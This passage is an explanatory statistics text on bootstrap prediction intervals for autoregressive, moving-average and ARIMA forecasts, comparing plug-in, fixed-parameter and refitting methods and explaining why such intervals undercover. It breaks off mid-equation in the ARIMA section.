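# Bootstrap prediction intervals for time-series forecasts, and when they undercover

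## What a prediction interval is and where forecast error comes from

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as monthly sales or yearly river flow. A forecast of its next value is usually a single number, which does not show how far off it may be. A prediction interval shows this with a pair of limits, computed from the data so far, that should contain a future value with a stated probability, often 80% or 95%. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives the example of a sales manager deciding how much stock to make, where too much is costly to store, too little loses sales, and a single "target" figure shows neither risk.

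The standard way to find the limits of a prediction interval goes back to the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. It assumes that the random shocks behind the series follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and computes the limits from a formula. The bootstrap instead simulates a thousand or more possible future values, using shocks that resemble those in the series' own past, and takes percentiles of these values as the limits. Intervals from both methods often undercover, meaning that they contain the future value less frequently than they should.

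### Coverage

Let the series have $n$ observations, $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let $h$ be the horizon, the number of steps ahead of the forecast. A prediction interval with limits $L$ and $U$ should satisfy

$$P(L \le y_{n+h} \le U) = 1 - \alpha.$$

The probability $1-\alpha$ is the nominal coverage. The empirical coverage is the share of future values that fall between the limits, and an interval undercovers when this share is below $1-\alpha$.

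Simulation is the easiest way to measure it, because the researcher can then produce as many futures as needed. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, generated a series from a known model, computed an interval from it, drew 1,000 future values that could have followed that same series, and counted how many landed inside. They repeated this for 1,000 series and averaged. (The count for one series is the conditional coverage of its interval, and it can sit well away from the average.)

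The stated probability applies to one value at one horizon. If a firm forecasts each month of the coming year with a separate 95% interval, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much larger than 5%. It would be 46% if the misses were independent, but it is somewhat lower in practice because neighbouring months share many of the same shocks.

### Three models

Most of the theory concerns three related models. In an autoregressive model of order $p$, or AR($p$), each value is a linear function of the previous $p$ values plus a new shock:

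$$y_t = \phi_0 + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + a_t.$$

The shock $a_t$ is the innovation. Innovations are independent of one another, with mean zero and a common variance $\sigma^2$. In a moving-average model of order $q$, or MA($q$), the value depends on recent innovations instead of recent values, so a shock affects the series for $q$ further steps and then drops out:

$$y_t = \mu + a_t + \theta_1 a_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q a_{t-q}.$$

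The ARIMA($p,d,q$) model combines the two and applies them to the changes in a series, which suits series such as prices that have no fixed level to return to. With $\nabla y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$ for the change from one step to the next, and $\nabla^d$ for taking changes $d$ times,

$$\nabla^d y_t = \phi_0 + \phi_1 \nabla^d y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p \nabla^d y_{t-p} + a_t + \theta_1 a_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q a_{t-q}.$$

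The forecaster can't observe the innovations or the true coefficients. They estimate the coefficients, usually by least squares, and use the residuals (the observed values minus the fitted values) as estimates of the past innovations. Chatfield warns against treating innovations, residuals and forecast errors as interchangeable. Residuals come from the same data used to estimate the coefficients, so they make the fit look better than it is. Real forecast errors typically have a larger variance than the residuals, sometimes much larger, partly because the model may be wrong or may stop holding.

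### Two parts of the forecast error

Suppose for now that the form of the model is right. There are then two forecasts to consider. One, $\tilde y_{n+h}$, is the forecast that someone who knew the true coefficients would make, by running the model equation forward with every future innovation set to zero. The other, $\hat y_{n+h}$, comes from the same recursion with estimated coefficients, and it is the only one available in practice. Pascual and colleagues split the error accordingly:

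$$y_{n+h} - \hat y_{n+h} = (y_{n+h} - \tilde y_{n+h}) + (\tilde y_{n+h} - \hat y_{n+h}).$$

The difference $y_{n+h} - \tilde y_{n+h}$ is due entirely to innovations that have not happened yet. It equals

$$\sum_{j=0}^{h-1} \psi_j\, a_{n+h-j},$$

where the moving-average weight $\psi_j$ is the effect that a shock of size one still has on the series $j$ steps later. The weight $\psi_0$ is always 1. In an AR(1) model $\psi_j = \phi_1^j$, so shocks fade geometrically. In an MA($q$) model $\psi_j$ is simply $\theta_j$, and zero after $q$ steps. Since the innovations are independent, the variance of this sum is $\sigma^2(\psi_0^2 + \dots + \psi_{h-1}^2)$, which cannot shrink as the horizon grows.

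The difference $\tilde y_{n+h} - \hat y_{n+h}$ is the estimation error. For an AR($p$) model one step ahead, Novo and Sánchez-Sellero (2025), in *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression*, write it as

$$(\phi_0 - \hat\phi_0) + (\phi_1 - \hat\phi_1) y_n + \dots + (\phi_p - \hat\phi_p) y_{n+1-p}.$$

The forecast multiplies errors in the coefficients by the last observed values, so a small error in $\hat\phi_1$ changes the forecast little when the series ends near zero and more when it ends far from zero. More data reduces this estimation error but not the error from future innovations.

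### The plug-in interval

The Box–Jenkins interval accounts only for future innovations. It takes the variance above, puts estimates in place of the unknown quantities, and assumes a normal distribution:

$$\hat y_{n+h} \pm z_{\alpha/2}\, \hat\sigma \sqrt{\hat\psi_0^2 + \hat\psi_1^2 + \dots + \hat\psi_{h-1}^2},$$

where $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the normal percentage point, 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1.28 for an 80% one. Snyder, Ord and Koehler, in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, call this the "plug-in" method.

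If a forecaster knows that a series follows an AR(1) model with no constant, a coefficient of 0.6 and normal innovations with variance 1, the only error one step ahead is the next innovation. The 95% interval is therefore the forecast plus or minus 1.96, and its length is 3.92. Three steps ahead, the error is a sum of three innovations with weights 1, 0.6 and 0.36. Its variance is the sum of the squared weights, 1.4896, so its standard deviation is 1.22 and the interval's length is 4.78. If the last observation was 2, the three-step forecast is $0.6^3 \times 2 = 0.43$ and the interval runs from −1.96 to 2.82.

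After that the interval hardly widens. Its length approaches 4.90, because the effects of shocks from many steps back have faded and the forecast is close to the long-run mean. With an integrated model, meaning one with $d$ of at least 1, the interval keeps widening without limit. Gu (2024), in *Forecasting*, gives the example of a series whose changes follow an AR(1) with coefficient 0.8. The standard deviation of its forecast error is 3.19 times that of one innovation at three steps and 6.62 times at six. With unit innovation variance, the 95% interval is about 12.5 long at three steps and 26 at six.

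### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

Some textbooks call all of these confidence intervals, as Chatfield notes, but the term usually refers to a range for a fixed, unknown quantity, such as the mean of the future value given the past. In the AR(1) example that mean is $\phi_1 y_n$, and the only doubt about it comes from estimating $\phi_1$. Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes (2017), in *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals*, give the usual large-sample interval for it, which at the 95% level is

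$$\hat\phi_1 y_n \pm 1.96\, |y_n| \sqrt{(1 - \hat\phi_1^2)/n}.$$

With 100 observations, an estimate of 0.6 and a last value of 2, the confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 1.51. The prediction interval for the next observation runs from −0.76 to 3.16, about six times as long. With a longer series, the confidence interval would shrink towards a point, but the prediction interval would stay about 3.92 long. A confidence interval used as a forecast range will therefore miss most future values, and it will miss more of them as the series gets longer.

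The formula is inconsistent because it treats $y_n$ as fixed when it multiplies the coefficient, but as random when it enters the estimate of that coefficient. Beutner and colleagues avoid this by estimating the coefficient from the early part of the series and conditioning on the late part. They prove that the resulting interval and the usual one converge as the series grows, provided that distant observations are nearly independent. This supports using the usual formula for long series, but does not show how well it works for short ones.

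### Two weak assumptions

The plug-in formula rests on normal innovations and on known parameters. Either assumption can fail, and the consequences are different.

One case that Pascual and colleagues simulated has innovations that are far from normal. Nine in ten come from a normal distribution centred at −1, and one in ten from a normal distribution centred at 9, both with variance 1. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 10, so the plug-in 95% limits one step ahead are the forecast plus or minus 6.2. That range includes practically all of the common innovations and almost none of the rare large ones, so coverage is 90% instead of 95%, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter exactly. In the simulations of an MA(2) model with these innovations, one-step coverage stayed near 90% as the sample grew (89.8%, 90.3% and 90.2% with 25, 50 and 100 observations). At 100 observations, 9.8% of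 future values lay above the interval and 0.01% below it, instead of 2.5% on each side.

Non-normal innovations do not always cause undercoverage. If they follow a centred exponential distribution, which is skewed to the right, a nominal 80% interval that assumes normality contains nearly 90% of future values one step ahead, and a 95% interval contains 94.8%. Every value outside either interval lies above the upper limit. An interval can therefore have average coverage near the nominal level and still be badly placed, which matters if running out of stock costs more than having too much.

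Treating estimated parameters as known lowers coverage even when the innovations are normal. Pascual and colleagues simulated an AR(2) model, $y_t = 1.75 y_{t-1} - 0.76 y_{t-2} + a_t$, with normal innovations, and computed nominal 80% intervals three steps ahead. The plug-in interval covered 70% of future values with 25 observations, 76% with 50 and 78% with 100. Chatfield puts the effect of parameter uncertainty on coverage at order $1/n$, so it roughly halves when the series doubles in length. He thinks it could matter for series shorter than about 50 observations, especially with many parameters and long horizons. Otherwise he considers the plug-in formula usually adequate, because an ill-chosen or changing model tends to be a larger source of error.

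The AR(1) example shows why many textbooks leave out estimation error, which has only a small effect on the interval. With 100 observations and a last value of 2, the estimation error has a variance of about 0.026, against 1 for the next innovation, and allowing for it would lengthen the interval from 3.92 to 3.97. With 25 observations, the interval would be 4.12 long. Leaving out estimation error matters more in the AR(2) example because the model has more coefficients to estimate, its shocks die away slowly, and errors in the coefficients compound over the three-step forecast. Forecasts more than one step ahead also involve products of estimated coefficients, which makes their errors non-normal even if the innovations are normal.

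### The bootstrap

The bootstrap uses the sample itself in place of an assumed distribution. Bradley Efron introduced it in 1979 for independent data. It draws a new sample from the observed one with replacement, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputes the statistic. Repeating this many times shows how much the statistic varies. Resampling individual observations from a time series would destroy the order that makes it forecastable. One remedy is to resample the residuals, which should be close to independent if the model fits, and use them in the model equation to generate a new series or its future values. The other is to resample blocks of consecutive observations, which preserves the dependence within each block. The simplest version for a forecast feeds randomly chosen residuals into the fitted model as the future innovations and takes percentiles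 of the simulated values as the interval's limits.

In the mixture example, about one residual in ten would be near 9, and the simulated futures would include such shocks at about the right rate. With enough data, the 95% limits would approach 2.9 below the forecast and 9.7 above it. That interval is almost the same length as the plug-in one, 12.6 against 12.4, but it is in the right place. This simplest version of the bootstrap still relies on the other assumption, that the estimated model is the true one. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (Wu and Politis, 2023) points out that its intervals typically undercover in finite samples for this reason. To include the estimation error, the simulation has to vary the coefficients as well as the shocks.

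## Building a percentile interval by resampling residuals

An interval whose limits are percentiles of simulated future values is a percentile interval. The simplest version uses one set of fitted coefficients throughout.

### The procedure for an AR($p$) model

Take a series $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a horizon $h$ and a nominal coverage of $1-\alpha$.

1. Fit the model by least squares and compute the $n-p$ residuals, $\hat a_t = y_t - \big(\hat\phi_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \hat\phi_k\, y_{t-k}\big)$.
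2. Subtract the mean of the residuals from each of them, so that they average zero.
3. Draw $h$ of these centred residuals at random, with replacement, and call them $a^*_{n+1}, \dots, a^*_{n+h}$. Starting from the last $p$ observed values, compute one simulated future step by step:
$$y^*_{n+j} = a^*_{n+j} + \hat\phi_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \hat\phi_k\, y^*_{n+j-k}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, h,$$
where $y^*_t$ is simply the observed $y_t$ for any time up to $n$.
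4. Repeat step 3 with fresh draws until there are $B$ bootstrap replicates of $y^*_{n+h}$, and sort them from smallest to largest.
5. Use the replicate with rank $(B+1)\alpha/2$ as the lower limit and the one with rank $(B+1)(1-\alpha/2)$ as the upper limit. For a 95% interval from 999 replicates, these are the 25th and the 975th.

Every simulated future starts from the last $p$ observations because an AR($p$) model depends on the past only through them. In an AR(1) model with a coefficient of 0.5 and no constant, the next value is centred on 1 if the series ended at 2, and on −1 if it ended at −2. Simulations that started from other values would describe how the series behaves in general rather than how it continues from the observed data.

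Centring matters because a nonzero average residual would push the simulated series in the same direction at every step. Residuals from least squares with a constant term average zero, but those from a fit without a constant, or by another method, usually do not. Pascual and colleagues also multiply the residuals by $\sqrt{(n-p)/(n-2p)}$, as the statistician Robert Stine had suggested, because residuals tend to be smaller than the innovations they estimate. For an AR(2) model the factor is 1.05 with 25 observations and 1.01 with 100.

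### An example by hand

Suppose the series is 1, −1, 0, 0, 2, 2 and the model is an AR(1) with no constant. The least-squares coefficient is the sum of the products of neighbouring values divided by the sum of the squares of the first five values, so $\hat\phi_1 = 3/6 = 0.5$. The residuals are −1.5, 0.5, 0, 2 and 1. Subtracting their mean, 0.4, gives the centred residuals −1.9, 0.1, −0.4, 1.6 and 0.6. Without centring, the simulated values would be too high on average by 0.4 one step ahead and by 0.6 two steps ahead.

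The point forecast two steps ahead is $0.5^2 \times 2 = 0.5$. We simulate one future by drawing two residuals, say 0.6 and then −0.4. The first simulated value is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.6 = 1.6$, and the second is $0.5 \times 1.6 - 0.4 = 0.4$. Nine such futures might come out as follows.

| Replicate | First shock | One step ahead | Second shock | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
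| 2 | −1.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −1.9 | −1.35 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.10 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.40 |
| 7 | −1.9 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | −1.9 | −0.60 |

For an 80% interval from nine replicates, the ranks are $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ and $10 \times 0.9 = 9$, so the limits are the smallest and largest values, −1.35 and 2.40. Another nine replicates could give different limits. Five residuals make only 25 equally likely pairs of shocks, and with thousands of replicates the limits would settle at −1.35 and 2.15. This second interval extends 1.85 below the forecast and 1.65 above it because the largest negative residual is larger in magnitude than the largest positive one.

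### The fixed-parameter bootstrap

The example keeps the coefficient at 0.5 in every replicate, so it is a fixed-parameter bootstrap. Cao, Febrero-Bande and colleagues (1997) proposed this version in *Saving computer time in constructing consistent bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive processes* for stationary AR models, in which the effect of a shock fades over time. It is also the usual textbook procedure. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2018) describe it in *Forecasting: Principles and Practice* for any method that yields one-step forecasts. The procedure adds a randomly drawn past error to the one-step forecast, treats the result as a new observation, forecasts again, and continues to the horizon.

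As Wu and Politis explain, a forecaster who knew the model and the distribution of the innovations could simulate future values and get the right distribution. The bootstrap runs the same simulation with the fitted model and the residuals in place of the true model and innovations. It therefore reproduces the part of the forecast error that comes from future innovations, including any skewness or outliers in them. It leaves out estimation error because each replicate treats $\hat\phi_1$ as the true value.

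This method is fast because the computer fits the model once, and each replicate then needs only $h$ random draws and a little arithmetic, however long the series is.

### Regenerating the past backwards

The refitting bootstrap varies the coefficients as well as the shocks. For each replicate, it generates an artificial series of the same length from the fitted model, re-estimates the coefficients on that series, and uses them to simulate one future path. The forecast has to start from where the real series ended, but the artificial series will end somewhere else.

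Thombs and Schucany solved this in 1990 by building each artificial series in reverse. A stationary AR($p$) process has the same correlations in both time directions, so the same coefficients also describe each value in terms of the $p$ values that come after it:

$$y^*_t = b^*_t + \hat\phi_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \hat\phi_k\, y^*_{t+k}, \qquad t = n-p, \dots, 1.$$

The procedure keeps the last $p$ observations fixed and generates the earlier ones backward in time. It draws the shocks $b^*_t$ from the backward residuals, which are the errors from predicting each observation from the ones after it. Every artificial series then has the same ending and a different past. The forecaster re-estimates the coefficients on each series and simulates the future from the shared ending, with resampled forward residuals as innovations. This reproduces both parts of the forecast error, the error in the estimated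 coefficients and the future innovations.

Backward residuals cause a problem of their own. In an AR(1) model with no constant, substituting the forward equation into the backward shock gives

$$b_t = y_t - \phi_1 y_{t+1} = (1 - \phi_1^2)\, y_t - \phi_1 a_{t+1}.$$

Each backward shock combines the next innovation with $y_t$, which contains all the earlier innovations, so neighbouring backward shocks have innovations in common. They are uncorrelated, which makes them independent if the innovations are normal but generally not otherwise. Drawing them at random as if they were independent is therefore generally wrong when the innovations are not normal, which is the case that motivates the bootstrap. McCullough (1994), in *Bootstrapping forecast intervals*, used a method of obtaining independent backward residuals and found that it affected the intervals.

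The backward scheme also works only for models that have a backward form. Pascual and colleagues point out that this rules out GARCH models, in which the variance of the innovations changes over time. The scheme does not suit moving-average models either, because their autoregressive form goes back indefinitely, so the whole sample would have to stay fixed.

### Regenerating the past forwards

Pascual, Romo and Ruiz dropped the requirement that the artificial series end where the real one did. Their refitting bootstrap for an AR($p$) model changes step 3 of the basic procedure and leaves the rest alone. For each replicate:

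- Generate an artificial series of length $n$ in the ordinary forward direction, from the fitted coefficients and resampled residuals.
- Estimate the coefficients on that series, giving $\hat\phi^*_0, \dots, \hat\phi^*_p$.
- Return to the real series and simulate one future from its last $p$ values, using the new coefficients and freshly drawn residuals.

The artificial series is used only to estimate coefficients. It needs $p$ starting values, whose influence fades as the series goes on. To reduce that influence further, Alonso (2004), in *A Fortran Routine For Sieve Bootstrap Prediction Intervals*, generates 100 extra values at the start of each artificial series and discards them.

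In the six-observation example, an artificial series that starts at 1 and has the five draws 0.1, 0.1, −0.4, 1.6 and 0.6 is 1, 0.6, 0.4, −0.2, 1.5, 1.35, and the coefficient estimated from it is 0.65. Simulating from the real last value, 2, with the shocks of replicate 1 in the table then gives 1.90 and 0.84, compared with 1.6 and 0.40 in the fixed-parameter version. If the five draws are instead 0.6, −1.9, 0.1, 1.6 and −0.4, the estimated coefficient is almost exactly zero, and the same two shocks give a two-step value of −0.40. With only six observations, the coefficient is so uncertain that it can move the two-step value as much as a large shock does. In a longer series, the re-estimated coefficients would cluster tightly around 0.5.

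The forward scheme may pair coefficients with last observations that don't match them. In real data, both come from the same series and so depend on each other. The forward scheme combines the real last observations with coefficients estimated from artificial series that end at different values, whereas the backward scheme uses artificial series that end with the real observations. The confidence-interval formula in the previous section has a similar inconsistency, whose effect disappears in long series.

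The case for the backward scheme is weaker when the coefficients have to be estimated. The last $p$ values contain everything relevant about the past only if the coefficients are known. Otherwise the rest of the series matters too, and Paul Kabaila questioned in 1993 whether intervals should be conditional on the last $p$ values. Pascual and colleagues suggest that the forward scheme may have a slight advantage, because the coefficient estimates vary less when the resampled series don't have to end in the observed values. In their simulations the two schemes had very similar coverage. Pan and Politis (2016), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions*, also study both schemes and conclude that bootstrap intervals can capture both innovation and estimation error.

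The forward scheme is now the more natural default, mainly because it only requires simulating from the model and fitting it. For the same reason, it can handle moving-average terms, which the next section covers.

### Random weights in place of artificial series

Novo and Sánchez-Sellero get varying coefficients without generating any artificial series. For each replicate they draw a random positive weight $w_t$ for every time point and choose the coefficients that minimise

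$$\sum_{t=p+1}^{n} w_t\, \lvert y_t - \phi_0 - \phi_1 y_{t-1} - \dots - \phi_p y_{t-p} \rvert.$$

The weights are independent of the data and of one another, with mean 1 and mean square 2. Draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 meet these conditions. The method simulates future values as in the forward scheme, using residuals from the original, unweighted fit. By default it minimises absolute errors instead of squared ones, which makes the estimates less sensitive to outliers.

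The weights work much like ordinary resampling. When time points are drawn with replacement, each appears once on average, with a variance close to 1, and an exponential weight has the same mean and variance. In the six-observation example, using squared errors to simplify the arithmetic, the weights 0.3, 1.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 emphasise the last step, where the series stayed at 2, and give a coefficient of 0.72. The weights 1.7, 0.6, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5 emphasise the first step, where the series fell from 1 to −1, and give 0.07. The method therefore reproduces both parts of the forecast error, as the two refitting schemes do.

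### What each version costs

Novo and Sánchez-Sellero timed all four on simulated AR(1) series, with 1,000 replicates and forecasts up to four steps ahead. The table gives average seconds per series.

| Version | Coefficients in each replicate | Parts of the forecast error | 50 observations | 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-parameter (Cao and colleagues) | The original estimates | Future innovations | 0.04 | 0.05 |
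| Backward refitting (Thombs and Schucany) | Re-estimated on a series built backwards | Both | 0.88 | 3.86 |
| Forward refitting (Pascual and colleagues) | Re-estimated on a series built forwards | Both | 0.90 | 4.07 |
| Random weights (Novo and Sánchez-Sellero) | Re-estimated with random weights | Both | 0.83 | 1.18 |

The backward and forward versions take practically the same time in these timings, although the backward scheme has a reputation for being slow and Pascual and colleagues gave its computational burden as one reason to replace it. Both versions generate and refit a full series for every replicate, so their running time grows with $n$. Random weights avoid generating the series but still need a refit.

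These running times don't matter for a single series. A retailer forecasting 10,000 products one after another, with 500 observations each, would need about 8 minutes for the fixed-parameter bootstrap, a little over 3 hours with random weights, and 11 hours with forward refitting. Faster code would shorten all of these times, but refitting would still take longer.

### What the consistency theorem covers

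Pascual and colleagues prove that their forward refitting bootstrap is consistent. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The series follows an ARIMA($p,d,q$) model.
- The innovations are independent with a common distribution, mean zero and a finite fourth moment, meaning that the average of $a_t^4$ is finite.
- The model is stationary once the forecaster has taken changes $d$ times, and its moving-average part is invertible, so that past observations determine the innovations.
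- The coefficient estimates are M-estimates, a class that minimises a total loss over the errors and includes least squares and least absolute deviations.

Then, for any fixed horizon $h$ and given the observed series, the distribution of the simulated value $y^*_{n+h}$ converges in probability to the true distribution of $y_{n+h}$ as $n$ grows. For a purely autoregressive model fitted by least squares, the convergence holds for almost every series if the innovations have a finite moment of some order above two. This weaker condition allows innovations from a $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which produces frequent outliers and has no finite fourth moment.

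The proof is easiest to follow for an AR(1) model, and in the 1999 working-paper version Pascual and colleagues write out the steps for short horizons. One step ahead, the simulated value is

$$y^*_{n+1} = \hat\phi^*_0 + \hat\phi^*_1 y_n + a^*_{n+1}.$$

As $n$ grows, the re-estimated coefficients converge to the true ones and the distribution of the resampled residuals converges to that of the innovations. The observed $y_n$ is a fixed number. The sum therefore converges to $\phi_0 + \phi_1 y_n + a_{n+1}$, which is the next value of the series. Two steps ahead,

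$$y^*_{n+2} = \hat\phi^*_0(1 + \hat\phi^*_1) + (\hat\phi^*_1)^2 y_n + \hat\phi^*_1 a^*_{n+1} + a^*_{n+2},$$

and the same reasoning applies to each term, because products and powers of the coefficients converge when the coefficients do. Longer horizons only add more such terms.

Refitting is meant to reproduce estimation error, but the consistency argument relies on that error vanishing as the series grows, so it gives no assurance about short series. A bootstrap with fixed parameters converges to the same distribution for the same reason, so consistency is not an argument for refitting. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so a forecaster cannot use it to judge whether 50 or 5,000 observations are enough. The AR(2) model with coefficients 1.75 and −0.76 satisfies every assumption, yet with 25 observations the refitting bootstrap's nominal 80% interval contained only 73% of values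 three steps ahead.

Novo and Sánchez-Sellero prove a similar result for random weights, but they require the density of the innovations to stay above some positive number wherever the innovations can fall. Such a density can only extend over a bounded range, so the condition excludes the normal, $t$ and chi-squared distributions used in their simulations. The method performs well in those simulations anyway, which suggests that the condition merely simplifies the proof, but for normal innovations the support comes from simulation and not from the theorem.

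### The number of replicates

The usual choice of 999 replicates comes from counting ranks. Suppose the replicates and the future value all came from the same continuous distribution. The 999 sorted replicates divide the line into 1,000 gaps, and the future value is equally likely to fall in any of them. There are 950 gaps between the 25th and 975th replicates, so the coverage is 95% on average. With 1,000 replicates and the same two ranks, it is 950/1,001, or 94.9%. The difference is negligible, and both 999 and 1,000 replicates are common. Pascual and colleagues used 1,000 for their interval simulations and 999 for plotting a forecast distribution.

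The same argument allows 95% intervals from as few as 39 replicates, with the smallest and largest as limits. Their average coverage would be right, but the limits would vary widely from one set of replicates to another. The coverage of an interval between two ranked replicates follows a beta distribution. At a nominal 95%, the standard deviation of coverage is 3.4 percentage points with 39 replicates, 1.5 with 199, 0.7 with 999 and 0.3 with 4,999. Two analysts who each use 999 replicates on the same series will therefore get slightly different limits, and the true coverage of their intervals will usually differ by about a percentage point or less.

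Higher nominal levels need more replicates. With 999 replicates, only five lie beyond each limit of a 99% interval, compared with 25 for a 95% interval. Random variation therefore changes the miss rate by about a third of its value at the 99% level and about a seventh at the 95% level. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero consider about 1,000 replicates necessary for 95% intervals and recommend more for higher levels.

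Extra replicates reduce simulation noise but cannot make up for a short series. With 25 observations, an AR(1) model has 24 residuals. For a one-step forecast, the fixed-parameter bootstrap can therefore produce only 24 different values, each with a probability of about 4%. Since that is more than 2.5%, the 95% limits will almost always be the forecast plus the smallest residual and the forecast plus the largest. Even if the residuals were the true innovations, a new innovation would fall outside the range of the 24 earlier ones with probability 2/25, so coverage would be 92% with either a thousand or a million replicates.

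### What software does by default

R's forecast package, which accompanies the textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, assumes normal errors by default when it computes prediction intervals. Setting `bootstrap=TRUE` switches to the fixed-parameter bootstrap described in the book, which adds resampled residuals to the fitted model's forecasts without refitting the model. The resulting interval no longer assumes normality but still leaves out estimation error.

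The book's example forecasts the Dow Jones index with the naïve method, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one, 3830. One step ahead, the normal 95% interval is 3787 to 3873 and the bootstrap interval is 3781 to 3871. Ten steps ahead, the normal interval is 3694 to 3966 and the bootstrap interval is 3687 to 3961. Refitting would change nothing in this example because the naïve method has no coefficients to estimate, but it could change the intervals a good deal for an ARIMA model with several coefficients and a short series. The course textbook chapter *Uncertainty Quantification* makes the same distinction and adds that simulating from one fitted model also ignores the uncertainty in choosing the order $p$.

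The R package qarPI, which Novo and Sánchez-Sellero published in March 2026, can refit the model. Its functions are `pi_CB` for the fixed-parameter bootstrap, `pi_TS` for the backward scheme, `pi_PRR` for the forward scheme and `pi_AR_perc` for random weights. They all default to 1,000 replicates, a 95% interval and an AR(1) model, so the user has to set the order for longer models. The forward function also estimates by least absolute deviations by default, whereas Pascual and colleagues used least squares in their autoregressive simulations, available here with `method="OLS"`.

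If a program's documentation doesn't mention refitting, its simulated values can show whether it refits the model. For an AR(1) model with 100 observations, a fixed-parameter bootstrap can produce at most 99 different values one step ahead, however many replicates it runs. A refitting bootstrap re-estimates the coefficients in every replicate, so nearly all of its simulated values will differ from one another.

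## Moving-average and ARIMA models

A forecast from an AR($p$) model starts from the last $p$ observations. A forecast from a model with moving-average terms also requires the last $q$ innovations, which are unobserved, so the forecaster has to reconstruct them from the whole series.

### Reconstructing the past innovations

For an MA(2) model with mean zero, rearranging the model equation gives a recursion for the residuals:

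$$\hat a_t = y_t - \hat\theta_1 \hat a_{t-1} - \hat\theta_2 \hat a_{t-2}.$$

The recursion needs two residuals from before the series began. Pascual and colleagues set them to zero, the average value of an innovation.

For the six-observation series from the previous section (1, −1, 0, 0, 2, 2), estimated coefficients of −0.3 and 0.7 give residuals of 1, −0.7, −0.91, 0.22, 2.70 and 2.66. The one-step forecast is $-0.3 \times 2.66 + 0.7 \times 2.70 = 1.09$, and the two-step forecast is $0.7 \times 2.66 = 1.86$. Every later forecast is zero, the model's mean.

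Starting from zero puts an error into the early residuals. With these coefficients, the error shrinks by a factor of about 0.84 per step, so 1% of it is left after 25 observations. It lasts longer when the model is nearly non-invertible. In an MA(1) model with a coefficient of 0.95, 28% of the error remains after 25 observations and 0.6% after 100. Pascual and colleagues suggest using the Kalman filter, an algorithm for estimating unobserved quantities, to get better residuals.

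### Why the backward scheme fails

The backward scheme has to hold fixed every observation that the forecast depends on, and in an MA model that is the whole sample. Substituting the residual recursion into the one-step forecast for the model above gives

$$-0.3\,y_n + 0.61\,y_{n-1} + 0.39\,y_{n-2} - 0.31\,y_{n-3} - 0.37\,y_{n-4} + \dots$$

The eleventh weight is still 0.12.

Wall and Stoffer (2002) avoid this problem in *A state space approach to bootstrapping conditional forecasts in ARMA models*. They write the model in terms of its state, a short list of numbers that summarises everything in the past that affects the future. For an MA(2) model, the state amounts to the forecasts of the next two values. Their method fixes the final state and the final innovation, then generates the earlier values backwards. In a test on an MA(2) model with exponential innovations and 49 observations, the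 bootstrap forecast errors had the same asymmetry and small bias as the true ones. However, Wall and Stoffer did not measure coverage, and they called their results "more suggestive than complete".

### The recursion for an MA(2) model

The forward refitting bootstrap needs no such derivation and works much as it does for an AR model:

1. Estimate the coefficients, compute the residuals by the recursion above and centre them.
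2. Generate an artificial series of length $n$ from $y^*_t = \hat\mu + a^*_t + \hat\theta_1 a^*_{t-1} + \hat\theta_2 a^*_{t-2}$, using resampled residuals, and estimate the coefficients again on that series.
3. Return to the real series and simulate one future with the new coefficients:

$$
\begin{aligned}
y^*_{n+1} &= \hat\mu^* + a^*_{n+1} + \hat\theta^*_1 \hat a_n + \hat\theta^*_2 \hat a_{n-1},\\
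y^*_{n+2} &= \hat\mu^* + a^*_{n+2} + \hat\theta^*_1 a^*_{n+1} + \hat\theta^*_2 \hat a_n,\\
y^*_{n+3} &= \hat\mu^* + a^*_{n+3} + \hat\theta^*_1 a^*_{n+2} + \hat\theta^*_2 a^*_{n+1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each replicate and take percentiles.

The starred shocks are new draws in every replicate. The last two residuals, $\hat a_{n-1}$ and $\hat a_n$, stay the same across replicates, as the last $p$ observations do in an AR model. These residuals no longer appear from the third step on.

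But residuals, unlike observations, depend on the estimated coefficients. Lu and Wang (2020), in *Bootstrap Prediction Interval for ARMA Models with Unknown Orders*, therefore recompute the past residuals from the real data with each replicate's coefficients. Suppose one replicate's coefficients in the example above are −0.5 and 0.5. With the original residuals held fixed, the one-step value before adding the new shock is 0.02. Recomputing changes the last two residuals from 2.70 and 2.66 to 2.31 and 3.22, and the one-step value becomes −0.45.

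Recomputing reflects more faithfully how the forecast error arises, but it is unclear how much it improves coverage. Lu and Wang measured coverage on future values simulated from the fitted model rather than the true one, so one cannot tell from their figures whether an interval allows enough for estimation error.

### The recursion for an integrated model

An integrated model describes changes, but the forecaster usually wants an interval for the level. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz, in *Effects of parameter estimation on prediction densities* (2001), write out the steps for an ARIMA(1,1,1) model without a constant. Replacing each change by the difference of two levels gives

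$$y_t = (1+\phi_1)\,y_{t-1} - \phi_1 y_{t-2} + a_t + \theta_1 a_{t-1}.$$

The artificial series starts from the first two real observations and follows this equation with the estimated coefficients. After re-estimation, the simulated future starts from the last two observations and the last residual:

$$
\begin{aligned}
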